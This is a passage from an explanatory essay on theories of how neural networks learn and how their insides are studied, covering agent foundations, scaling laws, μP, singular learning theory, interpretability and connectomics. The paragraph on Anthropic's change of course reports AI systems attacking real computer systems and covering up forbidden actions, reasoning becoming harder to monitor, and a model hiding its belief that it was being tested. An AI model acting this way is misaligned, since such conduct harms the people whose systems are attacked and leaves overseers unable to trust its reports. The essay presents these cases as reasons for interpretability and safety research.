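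Soares compared the mistakes he worried about to a decision by the designers of the C programming language in the early 1970s. They marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, which has caused security holes in programs ever since. He thought a serious flaw would more often keep the system from working than cause a disaster.

The argument shows that testing leaves a gap, but a theory of ideal reasoning might not fill it. Outside reviewers doubted that it would. In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder of AI safety research, had seven computer science professors and a graduate student review five of MIRI's papers. Some reviewers found some of the work new and impressive, but Open Philanthropy tentatively concluded that the work had little potential to reduce risks compared with other technical research.

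In 2017, Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical safety, agreed that AIXI and similar theories were unsatisfactory and that developers would need a good reason to trust an advanced system. But Dewey could find no case in which anyone had used a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning to fix or even explain a real AI system. Dewey estimated about a 20% chance that a mature version of MIRI's theory would help significantly, or about 10% after allowing for other research that might do the same job. Dewey thought it was more promising to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

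Soares answered that probability theory had been very useful in machine learning even though nobody builds a perfect probabilistic reasoner, and that a theory of logical uncertainty might be useful in the same way. He thought AIXI had less influence because it combined ideas the field already had. Later in 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, partly because a leading machine learning researcher had reviewed the logical induction paper very favourably.

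Since then, developers have trained their systems largely on human examples and preferences, much as Dewey expected, and no leading model uses logical induction. That counts against MIRI's theory as a tool for the systems people built, but it doesn't resolve the original worry about whether those systems are safe.

In 2018 MIRI announced new research that it would mostly keep private, and in 2020 it reported that this work had gone more slowly than it had hoped. In 2024 it made policy and public communication its priorities because it no longer expected technical research to succeed in time, not because it had decided that the theory was unnecessary. Its agent foundations team left that year. Research on agent foundations continues elsewhere on a smaller scale. Cifuentes, for example, works at Dovetail Research with funding from a British government agency.

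In 2025 Alex Altair, who founded Dovetail, argued that agent foundations is not really mathematics and not really science. The theorems are mathematics that anyone can check, but a proof about logical inductors cannot show that resisting efficient traders is the right definition of good reasoning, and no natural object, like a planet or a cell, exists to compare the definition with. Richens and colleagues came closest to an ordinary scientific test when they trained agents that broke their assumptions and found that the prediction still roughly held. Natural latents may be testable too, since researchers could look for variables that meet the two conditions and check whether separately trained networks represent them.

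## Theory and experiment on how neural networks learn

Unlike agent foundations, a theory of how neural networks learn can be compared with a real object. Anyone with a computer can train a network and see whether it does what the theory predicts. Simon and colleagues argue that such comparisons have already produced the beginnings of a theory. They call it learning mechanics because, like mechanics in physics, it describes how a system changes over time. It deals mostly in averages over many parameters and examples, and it aims for numerical predictions that an experiment could prove wrong.

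They offer five kinds of evidence: simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, limits in which networks become infinitely large, empirical laws such as scaling laws, rules for choosing training settings, and features that very different networks share.

### Why older theory fell short

Statistical learning theory asks how well a model that fits its training examples will do on new ones. The classic approach compares the number of examples with the number of functions the model could have learned. If a model could have learned any of H functions and trained on n examples, then with 95% confidence its error rate on new examples is higher than its error rate in training by at most

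√( (ln H + 3) / 2n )

Suppose a network has a million parameters of 32 bits each and trains on 50,000 pictures. H is then 2 to the power of 32 million, and the formula gives about 15. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this guarantee is worthless. Yet networks of that size often do well on new pictures.

In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that a better count would not fix this. They trained standard image networks on pictures with random labels, and the networks learned the labels perfectly, although random labels contain no pattern that applies to new pictures. The same networks did well on new pictures when the labels were real. An explanation of the difference therefore has to include the data and the training process, not only what a network could learn. Simon and colleagues think the questions behind the older theory were good, such as how training picks a good function out of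 so many, but that answering them requires a close study of training.

Such a study is unusually easy to do, because a researcher can repeat a training run with one factor changed, and a small network may take only minutes to train. Simon and colleagues use this ease of experiment to answer the objection that people have looked for a theory for decades without finding one. Networks that work well are fairly recent, and some of the regularities that need explaining appeared only in the large models of the last few years.

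### A network simple enough to solve

A unit in an ordinary neural network adds up its inputs and then applies a nonlinear function to the sum, for example by replacing negative numbers with zero. Without this second step, the network is linear and can compute only what a single layer could, however many layers it has. Training a linear network with several layers is still complicated, because the weights in different layers multiply each other.

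Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, found formulas for how such networks learn. They split the relationship between inputs and outputs into separate patterns, each with a strength s. In data about animals, a strong pattern might separate birds from fish, and a weaker one robins from canaries. In the simplest case, a two-layer network represents a pattern with one weight in each layer. If both weights equal w, their combined strength is a = w², and training should bring a up to s. Gradient descent with very small steps changes each weight at the rate w(s − a). Since a = w², it changes at 2w times that rate:

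da/dt = 2a(s − a)

A pattern that the network has barely begun to learn therefore improves very slowly, because a is close to zero. Starting from a₀, the network has half learned the pattern at time

t = ln((s − a₀) / a₀) / 2s

With a₀ = 0.001, that is about 3.5 time units for a pattern of strength 1 and 6.2 for one of strength 0.5.

| Time | Share learned, s = 1 | Share learned, s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
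| 2 | 5% | 1% |
| 4 | 75% | 10% |
| 6 | 99% | 45% |
| 8 | 100% | 86% |

In a single-layer network, the equation would be da/dt = s − a, and every pattern would be half learned after about 0.7 time units, whatever its strength. The order in which patterns appear therefore comes from having more than one layer.

The formulas assume inputs with no correlations between them and specially chosen starting weights. To see how much these assumptions matter, Saxe and colleagues trained networks from small random weights on 32 items with 1,000 features each, generated by a branching process like a family tree. The formulas were a reasonable approximation for linear networks and for one with the nonlinear step put back. Saxe and colleagues warned that the match for the nonlinear network probably depends on the task. The trained networks also had long periods of little progress followed by rapid improvement.

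A sudden jump in ability can therefore happen without a sudden change in training, and here the equation predicts when the jump will come. Doing the same for a language model would require a list of the patterns in its training text and their strengths, which nobody has. Simon and colleagues also acknowledge that no general solvable model exists for deep networks with the nonlinear step.

### Very wide networks

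Theorists study neural networks with infinitely wide layers, much as physicists derive the ideal gas law for an infinite number of particles and then apply it to real containers. A network's behavior in this limit depends on how its designer scales the output.

Suppose a network's output adds up the values of 10,000 units, each of which starts at random near 1 or −1. These values mostly cancel, so their sum is typically around 100, the square root of 10,000. Dividing by 100 gives an output of around 1. To raise that output by 1, training has to raise each unit's value by only 0.01, because 10,000 × 0.01 / 100 = 1. In wider networks each unit changes even less. In the limit of infinite width, the units keep their random starting features and training only adjusts how the network combines them, which researchers call the lazy regime. If the designer divides by 10,000 instead, each unit's value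 has to change by 1, so the units must learn new features, which is called the rich regime.

Theorists can accurately predict how well a lazy network, which doesn't learn features, will do on new examples. But because real networks learn features, the theory often overestimates how much data they need.

An experiment by Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues, which Simon and colleagues repeated, shows both regimes in a network of only 200 units. The researchers trained it to imitate a smaller network with three units. When they multiplied its output by 30, its weights hardly moved, although the loss fell. When they multiplied the output by 0.1, the weights grew and lined up with the smaller network's three units.

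Many theorists believe that practical networks are rough approximations to infinitely large ones, much as a weather model on a grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis. Much of the theory relies on it, but nobody has stated it precisely or proved it.

### Settings that transfer from small models to large ones

The study of wide networks has also produced the field's best-known practical result, which concerns how developers choose the learning rate and other settings before training. Trying twenty learning rates on a very large model is too expensive, and the best rate for a small model is usually wrong for a large one. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) reports one test in which the best rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten as layers grew from 256 to 8,192 units.

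Theorists worked out how to change a network's settings with its width so that it stays in the rich regime, a scheme called the maximal update parametrization, or μP. With Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, if the hidden layers are m times wider, their learning rate is divided by m. The theory predicts that the best base learning rate should then be about the same at every width.

The experiments in *Tensor Programs V* agreed with this. The researchers tuned a model with 40 million parameters and copied its settings to one with 6.7 billion, which then outperformed the published results for the GPT-3 model of that size. Tuning used 7% as much compute as pre-training the larger model. *GQA-μP* (2026) reported that the variance of the best learning rate across model sizes was 1.34 with standard settings and 0.0475 with μP.

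The theory's prediction has held up better than its explanation. The theory assumes that training updates line up with a layer's inputs much better than its random starting weights do, by a factor that grows with the square root of the width. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, measured this in language models and found that it was true only briefly before the factor fell to about 1 at every width. For the rest of training, the best learning rate transferred because of weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. Kosson and colleagues could get most of the benefit of μP by changing how they raised the learning rate at the start of training. So the theory made a correct and useful prediction partly for the wrong reason, and checking only the final result would not have revealed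 this.

A common objection is that developers have built these systems with very little theory. One AI safety researcher who reviewed the paper by Simon and colleagues called μP the notable exception, but added that engineers could have found such rules by experiment or with rough toy models. The engineers this reviewer had talked to did not find academic theory of this kind useful for large language models. Kosson and colleagues, however, list several openly documented language models that used variants of μP. They also note that OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites a key paper on μP, and that configuration files for xAI's Grok-2 suggest its use.

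Simon and colleagues reply that theories of small parts of the process can be useful long before anyone has a complete theory, and they point to new optimisers that theory helped inspire. That is reasonable, but these uses of theory save compute, so they support Kelly's claim that working without a theory is wasteful. They do not show that AGI is impossible without one.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law predicts a model's loss before anyone trains it. The best-known formula comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), for which researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models:

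L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers find the five constants by fitting the formula to models they have already trained. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, obtained

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

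| Parameters | Tokens | Loss due to limited size | Loss due to limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.974 |
| 140 billion | 2.8 trillion | 0.0640 | 0.0583 | 1.940 |

The 70-billion-parameter model corresponds to Chinchilla, which gave the formula its usual name. Training it takes about 4,900 times as much compute as training the smallest model, because compute is roughly proportional to N × D. At a loss of 2.530, a model typically assigns the correct next token a probability of about 8%. At 1.974 the probability is about 14%, and at the limit of 1.8172 it is about 16%.

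Developers use the formula to decide how to divide their compute between a larger model and more data. The original fit wrongly implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while two other methods in the same paper gave about 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla itself. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 data points from the colours of dots in a published graph, refitted the formula, and also got about 20. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that the published constants were rounded too heavily. The reported uncertainty was also so small that justifying it would have taken around 600,000 training runs.

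A harder test is to predict models much larger than those used for the fit. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula's predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, traced much of the error to the plus sign between the two terms. It implies that extra data helps a small model exactly as much as a large one, whereas their measurements showed that it helps a large one more. They added an exponent k:

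L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

On their own set of training runs, the new formula reduced the error for models with about ten times the compute from 5.2% to 0.7%. When they fitted both formulas using only the runs with less compute, the error was 14.6% for the old formula and 1.2% for the new one. When they fitted both to all of an older set of runs, the new formula was only slightly better at the largest scales, with an error of 2.3% compared with 2.5%. An error of 5% is large here because at a loss of 2 it equals 0.1, about three times what Chinchilla would gain from doubling both its size and its data. The best ratio of tokens to parameters at the scale of the largest models differs by a factor of 100 between the two formulas.

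These are empirical laws, like Ohm's law, and fitting one doesn't explain why loss falls in this way. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) derived the data exponent from two properties of the text. The first is that correlations between tokens weaken with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−β). (This β is not the one in the Chinchilla formula.) The second is that the avoidable uncertainty about the next token, given n tokens of context, falls as n^(−γ).

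With P tokens of training data, random noise in the measured correlations is about P^(−1/2). A model can learn to use a token n places back only if the correlation at that distance stands out from the noise. The longest useful context therefore grows as P^(1/(2β)), and the avoidable loss falls as

P^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88. A model should then need about 3.4 times as much data to use twice as much context, and doing so should remove about 20% of the avoidable loss. The predicted exponent is 0.185 for TinyStories and 0.141 for a set of Wikipedia articles. Networks they trained on different amounts of each dataset improved at rates consistent with these predictions.

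This is a real prediction, because nobody adjusted the formula to fit the learning curves, but it is limited. The theory covers only models limited by a lack of data, the tests reached useful contexts of only a few tens of tokens, and estimating γ required trained networks. The theory also assumes that a network quickly learns to use whatever context it can detect. Cagnetta and colleagues checked this assumption for some of their networks but expect it to be false for shallow ones.

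A bigger objection to scaling laws is that they predict only an average loss. Suppose a new ability affects one token in 10,000 and lowers the loss on those tokens by 5. The average loss falls by only 0.0005. If the average loss is about 2, a formula with an error of 1% could be off by 0.02, forty times as much, so the ability could appear without a noticeable change in the loss.

Simon and colleagues accept that a model's behaviour matters and that their theory is far removed from it. They compare learning mechanics to physics, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. The same safety researcher replied that learning mechanics does not try to explain the algorithms inside a particular network. If so, it could succeed completely and still not be a theory of all of deep learning, let alone a tool for checking whether a model is safe.

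### The edge of stability

Scaling laws describe only the end of training. A surprising regularity also appears during training, and theorists have explained much of this one.

The one-parameter network described earlier, which predicts 6 from an input of 2, has a loss curvature of 8. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the parameter's distance from the right answer by 1 − 8η, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.05, each step shrinks the distance to 60% of its previous value. With η = 0.3, the factor is −1.4, so the parameter jumps back and forth across the answer and gets further away each time. In general, gradient descent on a loss with constant curvature is stable only if the curvature is below 2/η.

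The loss of a real network curves differently in different directions and at different points. Researchers call the largest curvature at the current point the sharpness. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that, in three kinds of network and at a range of learning rates, the sharpness rose until it reached 2/η and then stayed at or just above that value while the network continued to learn. From the simple case alone, one would expect either the sharpness to stay well below this limit or training to fail once the sharpness exceeded it.

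Later work explained why training does not diverge. When the sharpness exceeds the limit, the parameters start to oscillate, and the oscillation pushes them towards a region of lower sharpness. The oscillation then dies down, and the sharpness can rise again. In 2025 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues turned this account into equations for the average path of the parameters, and these equations closely matched the training of real networks.

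Theorists understand less about why the sharpness rises in the first place. They have proved that it rises in deep linear networks but have no quantitative explanation for realistic ones. The sharpness settles at a fixed value when gradient descent uses all the training data at every step, but developers almost never train this way. When each step uses a small random sample, the learning rate still affects the sharpness, but the sharpness does not settle.

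### What different networks have in common

The fifth kind of evidence is that different networks often learn in similar ways, so a theory of one may be useful for others. Some image generators start from random noise and remove it step by step. Simon and colleagues describe an experiment in which generators of quite different designs, trained on the same pictures, produced nearly identical images from the same noise. The similarity probably comes from the data and from features that the designs share, so a theory might be able to ignore most of the other details. Theorists have since predicted some of what such generators produce by assuming that they work mainly on small patches of the image.

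Some researchers also claim that language and vision models represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve. This claim is less secure, because the trend depends on which method researchers use to compare representations.

If networks are alike because of the data, perhaps people need a theory of data. Simon and colleagues answer that people need both that and a theory of how networks learn from data. But they list the theory of natural data among their open problems, and classical theory mostly used very simplified data. Another reviewer, who works on learning mechanics and liked its resemblance to physics, had not yet found a satisfying theory of data. Cagnetta and colleagues made progress by measuring two properties of text without describing the rest of it. That may work for an average such as loss, but predicting whether a model will learn a particular skill probably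 requires knowing much more about what is in the text.

### Singular learning theory

A separate line of research goes back to the question of why networks with so many parameters do well on new examples. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe set out in a 2009 book, measures how many settings of the parameters work nearly as well as the best one. Let V(ε) be the volume of all the settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, ignoring a slowly changing factor,

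V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. If the loss is u² + v², where u and v are weights, the settings with a loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1, or half the number of parameters. The two-layer linear network from before has a loss of (s − uv)², with s above zero. Its loss is zero everywhere on the curve uv = s, because a change in one weight can offset a change in the other. The settings with a loss below ε form a strip along this curve whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is only ½. Making ε 100 times smaller shrinks the area 100-fold in the first case and 10-fold in the second.

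Watanabe proved that, for large n, a Bayesian learner trained on n examples has an expected excess error of about λ/n on new data. Such a learner uses all settings of the parameters, weighted by how well they fit the examples. A model with a million parameters but a small λ would therefore do as well on new examples as a much smaller model.

The theory also predicts sudden changes. A Bayesian learner prefers the kind of solution with the lowest value of

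nL + λ ln n

where L is the average loss on the examples. Suppose a simple solution has a loss that is higher by 0.001 but a learning coefficient that is lower by 50. With 10,000 examples, its higher loss costs 10 and its simplicity saves about 460, so the learner prefers it. With a million examples the cost is 1,000 and the saving about 690, so the learner prefers the more accurate solution. The switch comes at about 670,000 examples.

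These are theorems about Bayesian learners. Real training follows a single path from one starting point, and the idea that it goes through corresponding phases is still a conjecture. Researchers test this by estimating a local version of λ from parameters near those of a network in training, and checking whether the estimate changes when the network's behaviour does. Simon and colleagues see this work as using different tools to search for the same mechanics of learning.

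### Poggio's two principles

Poggio and Gabrieli, who compared today's AI to electricity between Volta and Maxwell, also propose two principles that might fill the gap.

One is sparse compositionality, the idea that the functions worth learning are built from small parts, each with only a few inputs. A full table of results for a function of 16 variables, each with ten possible values, would need 10¹⁶ entries, far more than anyone could learn from examples. But if the function combines the variables in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, it has only 15 parts. Each part needs a table of 100 entries, or 1,500 in all.

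A theorem states that any function a computer can calculate efficiently has a layered form in which every part has only a few inputs, so a deep network of reasonable size can represent it. Poggio and Gabrieli conclude that deep networks are the right kind of model for learning. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find a suitable network. It also covers functions that nobody knows how to learn from examples, such as those in modern cryptography.

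The other principle, genericity, is meant to explain why training finds it. Poggio and Gabrieli suppose that real-world functions contain simple components strong enough to guide gradient descent from the start. A hard case is deciding whether a long string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. This function has a very sparse form, since a computer can go through the digits one at a time. But no single digit gives any hint of the answer, so gradient descent has almost nothing to follow. Such cases may be rare in nature. For example, the product xy has no term that depends on x or y alone, but measuring both quantities from a different zero point can turn it into (x + 1)(y + 1) = xy + x + y + 1, which has such terms.

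Poggio and Gabrieli call genericity a conjecture. Their version gives no number to compare with an experiment, so it is harder to test than the scaling exponent of Cagnetta and colleagues. To test it, someone would first have to measure how strong the simple components of real tasks are, and then show that this strength predicts how quickly networks learn them.

### From a theory of training to a theory of intelligence

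Suppose theorists could calculate, from a network's architecture, data, task and learning rule, what loss it would reach and in what order it would learn things. The title of Microsoft Research's *Physics of AGI* (2023), a page about a project to understand how intelligence emerges in language models, suggests that such a theory would be a science of general intelligence. Whether that is true depends on which half of the theory one considers.

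A theory of what makes natural data learnable would come close to a theory of intelligence. The "no free lunch" theorems imply that any theory of intelligence has to describe the regularities that make learning possible, and that description would apply to brains and to machines of very different designs. Poggio and Gabrieli therefore expect evolution and engineering to have relied on the same principles.

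The half about gradient descent is narrower. AIXI is intelligent by Hutter's definition but has no parameters to train, and brains may not learn by gradient descent either. Even for today's AI models, the gradient descent half leaves a good deal out. Developers improve these models after pre-training by rewarding good answers, and Simon and colleagues still ask whether solvable models can teach us anything useful about learning from rewards.

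Simon and colleagues compare the role of their theory to that of evolution, which makes sense of everything else in biology. The comparison is good, but evolutionary theory alone does not explain how a bird stays in the air. That required a theory of lift, which applies equally to aeroplanes. A theory of training could likewise explain why a network acquired the ability to plan without explaining what planning is or how the network does it.

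The theory may also come too late to help build the first AGI. Simon and colleagues expect a theory of learning to settle their ten open questions within the next decade, while Hassabis expects AGI in two or three years. Simon and colleagues also consider the objection that AI will work out the theory before people do. They think that, at least for a time, progress is more likely to come from scientists working with AI. They also argue that someone has to oversee AI systems unless people are willing to let those systems police themselves, and that a theory people can understand would help with this even if an AI system discovered it.

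## Studies of what happens inside trained networks and brains

Some researchers study the inside of a trained network rather than how it learned, as a biologist might dissect an animal without asking how it evolved. They have borrowed many of their methods from neuroscience and face some of the same problems.

### Marr's three levels

David Marr's distinction between the theory of a computation and its algorithm is part of a scheme he developed with Tomaso Poggio. People now usually describe it as three levels: the computational level, which is the theory; the algorithmic level, which is the procedure and the way it represents information; and the hardware.

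Marr's example was a cash register. At the computational level it does addition, and the theory of addition explains why the order of the items doesn't affect the total. At the algorithmic level it might use Arabic numerals and carry from one column to the next. At the hardware level, a digit might be stored as the position of a metal wheel or an electrical state in a chip.

Marr thought the computational level mattered most for designing a good system, but the hardware is often easier to observe. Someone who takes a cash register apart can see every wheel, but will find it hard to work out what the wheels are for without knowing about addition.

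### Features and circuits in a language model

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find the internal parts and steps that produce a trained network's outputs. Single units, or neurons, are the obvious parts to study first, but many seemed to have several unrelated functions. For example, one neuron in an image network responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern across many neurons. Researchers call such a pattern a feature. If a is the list of the neurons' activities, then

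a = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where each d is a feature's direction, or pattern, and each f is how strongly that feature is active.

For example, two neurons can represent three features if their activities are treated as a point on a plane and the features as directions 120° apart. A feature's reading is the dot product of the activities with its direction, with negative results set to zero. If one feature is active at strength 1, its reading is 1 and the others are 0. If two are active at that strength, each of them has a reading of ½. If all three are, they cancel out and every reading is 0. So the scheme works only if few features are active at once, which is plausible for language, since most sentences don't involve any given topic, such as Texas.

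In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, with a method from a companion paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025). They trained a second network to reproduce what the model's neurons do, using 30 million features of which only a few are active at a time. They labelled each feature based on the passages of text that activate it. Then, for a single prompt, they drew a graph showing which features strengthened or weakened others as the model produced its answer. The graph includes "error nodes" for whatever the second network gets wrong, which nobody can interpret. It also takes as given the model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words.

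When prompted to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model produced "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or it could have first identified the state as Texas and then found the capital. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "say a capital" to produce "Austin". There was also a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut as well.

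A graph of this kind describes the second network, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it by changing the original model's activity. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, it gave answers that were not capitals. Finally, they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

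To add 36 and 59, the model used one path to estimate that the sum is near 92 and another to work out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these give 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in quite different text, such as a citation to volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960, where predicting the year of publication required adding 36 and 1959.

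The study also found a simple form of planning. Before starting the second line of a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the model had active features for "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit". When they inserted a different planned word in 25 poems, the model ended the line with it 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined.

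These are good explanations at Marr's algorithmic level, but Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. They warn that finding nothing wrong with a model would be only modest evidence that it is safe. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous mechanism, and that a search would find the mechanism, if present, a quarter of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 7.7%.

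### Dead salmon and tangled neurons

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. Parts of its brain appeared to respond because the analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If each of 10,000 places has a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing to respond by luck, about ten will.

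Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability has the same problem. Several of its methods, including some that intervene on the network, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat every explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against specific alternatives. The Sacramento experiment looks fairly safe from this criticism because the researchers had predicted which of many thousands of possible words the network would produce. Their labels are less secure because they depend on a person's interpretation of some examples.

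A more basic dispute is whether the networks were ever tangled. Nick Cammarata helped publish the original example of superposition, in which a car feature in an image network appeared to spread into neurons for dogs. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now considers this a misreading. A 2023 study found about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable. Using better tools on a newer model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, counting a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately.

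In this account, neurons that seem to have unrelated jobs usually started with one job and developed the others from it. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. But Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that single neurons are also useful in practice. The neurons they selected generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. Neurons also helped them show that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seem to hide it instead.

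If Cammarata is right, much of the difficulty came from poor tools and design flaws in early networks. That would encourage anyone hoping to explain networks mechanistically, but a list of what each neuron does would still not explain how billions of connections between neurons produce a proof or a plan.

### Anthropic's change of course

In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that fully explaining models was no longer its main aim. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had tried for years to break models into understandable parts and describe how those parts together produce behaviour. Over the previous year it had moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months.

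Most of the reasons are about urgency. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what had driven those decisions. Reading a model's written reasoning was also becoming a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more than earlier Claude models without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Lindsey adds that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is going well.

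*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates a language model's internal activations into text. It uses two copies of the model. One writes a description of the activations, and the other tries to rebuild them from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model seemed to believe it was being tested but did not say so.

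The training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so a false sentence could remain if it helped the second copy. The researchers therefore checked their findings with other methods. The tool may be good enough to detect problems even if no one knows how the model works, just as a doctor can use a thermometer without a theory of fever.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier to work on more practical problems, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). If two of the best-equipped teams are no longer mainly looking for a full explanation, developers will probably build more capable systems before anyone has one, though neither decision shows that a full explanation is impossible.

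### Wiring diagrams of the worm and the fly

In 1986, John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published a nearly complete wiring diagram of the 302 neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans*. Martin Chalfie and colleagues had already used the wiring to work out how the worm backs away from a touch. They picked likely neurons from the diagram, destroyed them with a laser, and watched which worms stopped responding.

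Forty years later, nobody can predict the worm's behaviour in general from the diagram. It doesn't show how strong each connection is, or reliably whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron. Neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they have no direct connection to. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded the others, and the responses differed from what they had expected from the anatomy.

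In 2024 a large collaboration published the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues have already used the diagram to make predictions. They simulated the brain with very simple neurons, using the number of contacts between two cells as the strength of their connection. By switching on the simulated neurons that taste sugar, they identified neurons that real flies use to start feeding.

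Janne Lappalainen and colleagues knew how 64 types of cell in the fly's visual system are connected, but not the strengths of the connections. They guessed that the circuit's function was to detect motion, built an artificial network with the same wiring, and trained it on that task. Its units then behaved much like the matching cells in 26 earlier studies. In addition to the wiring diagram, the researchers needed a hypothesis at Marr's computational level, and gradient descent to fill in what the diagram left out.

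The fly's sense of direction is an even better case for theory. In the 1990s theorists proposed that animals keep track of their heading with a ring of neurons in which neighbours excite each other and distant neurons inhibit each other. A single bump of activity would then move round the ring as the animal turned. In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman saw such a bump in a ring-shaped part of the fly's brain, and later work showed that the wiring was much as the theory required. Someone with only the wiring diagram might have noticed the ring but would have had to guess its function.

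### Neuroscience on a microchip

The methods of neuroscience are hard to check because nobody knows the right answer for a brain. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried them on a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502, which was used in the Apple I and early games consoles. Another team had photographed the chip and mapped its 3,510 transistors so accurately that a simulation could run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated three of these games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as behaviours of an animal.

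"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes removing transistors one at a time from a simulated chip running three video games, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to parts of the brain. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some of the others stopped only one game. Each of those transistors did something simple, such as helping to add two digits, that happened to be essential to that game, so it would be a mistake to conclude that any of them was specialized for *Donkey Kong*.

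Jonas and Kording applied methods from neuroscience to a microprocessor. An algorithm that sorts cells by their connections found several types of transistor, although the chip physically has only one. They also analysed the activity of single transistors, the statistics of groups of them, and recordings of the whole chip. The results looked rather like those from brains, but they did not show what any student of computer engineering learns, that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and goes on to the next.

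The simulation already recorded every transistor and every wire, at about 1.5 gigabytes a second, so more data could not have helped. The chip should also have been easier to understand than a brain, because it has fewer parts and they behave the same way every time.

The comparison is a little unfair to neuroscience. The chip plays *Donkey Kong* by running a program stored in memory, so no list of important transistors could explain the game, whereas large parts of a brain do specialise in particular jobs. Jonas and Kording also accept that removing transistors would have taught them more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Still, knowing where a function happens is only a first step towards explaining it. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014) makes the same point with a parable, in which a researcher compares a hundred computers damaged with a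 hammer and learns that the video card is necessary for the display.

The test applies quite directly to artificial networks, where researchers also have access to every part. Lindsey and colleagues could recognise the model's steps from Dallas to Austin because they already knew what states and capitals are. If a more capable model used a concept that people don't have, the features for that concept would be as easy to record as those for Texas but much harder to label.

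### Dopamine and prediction error

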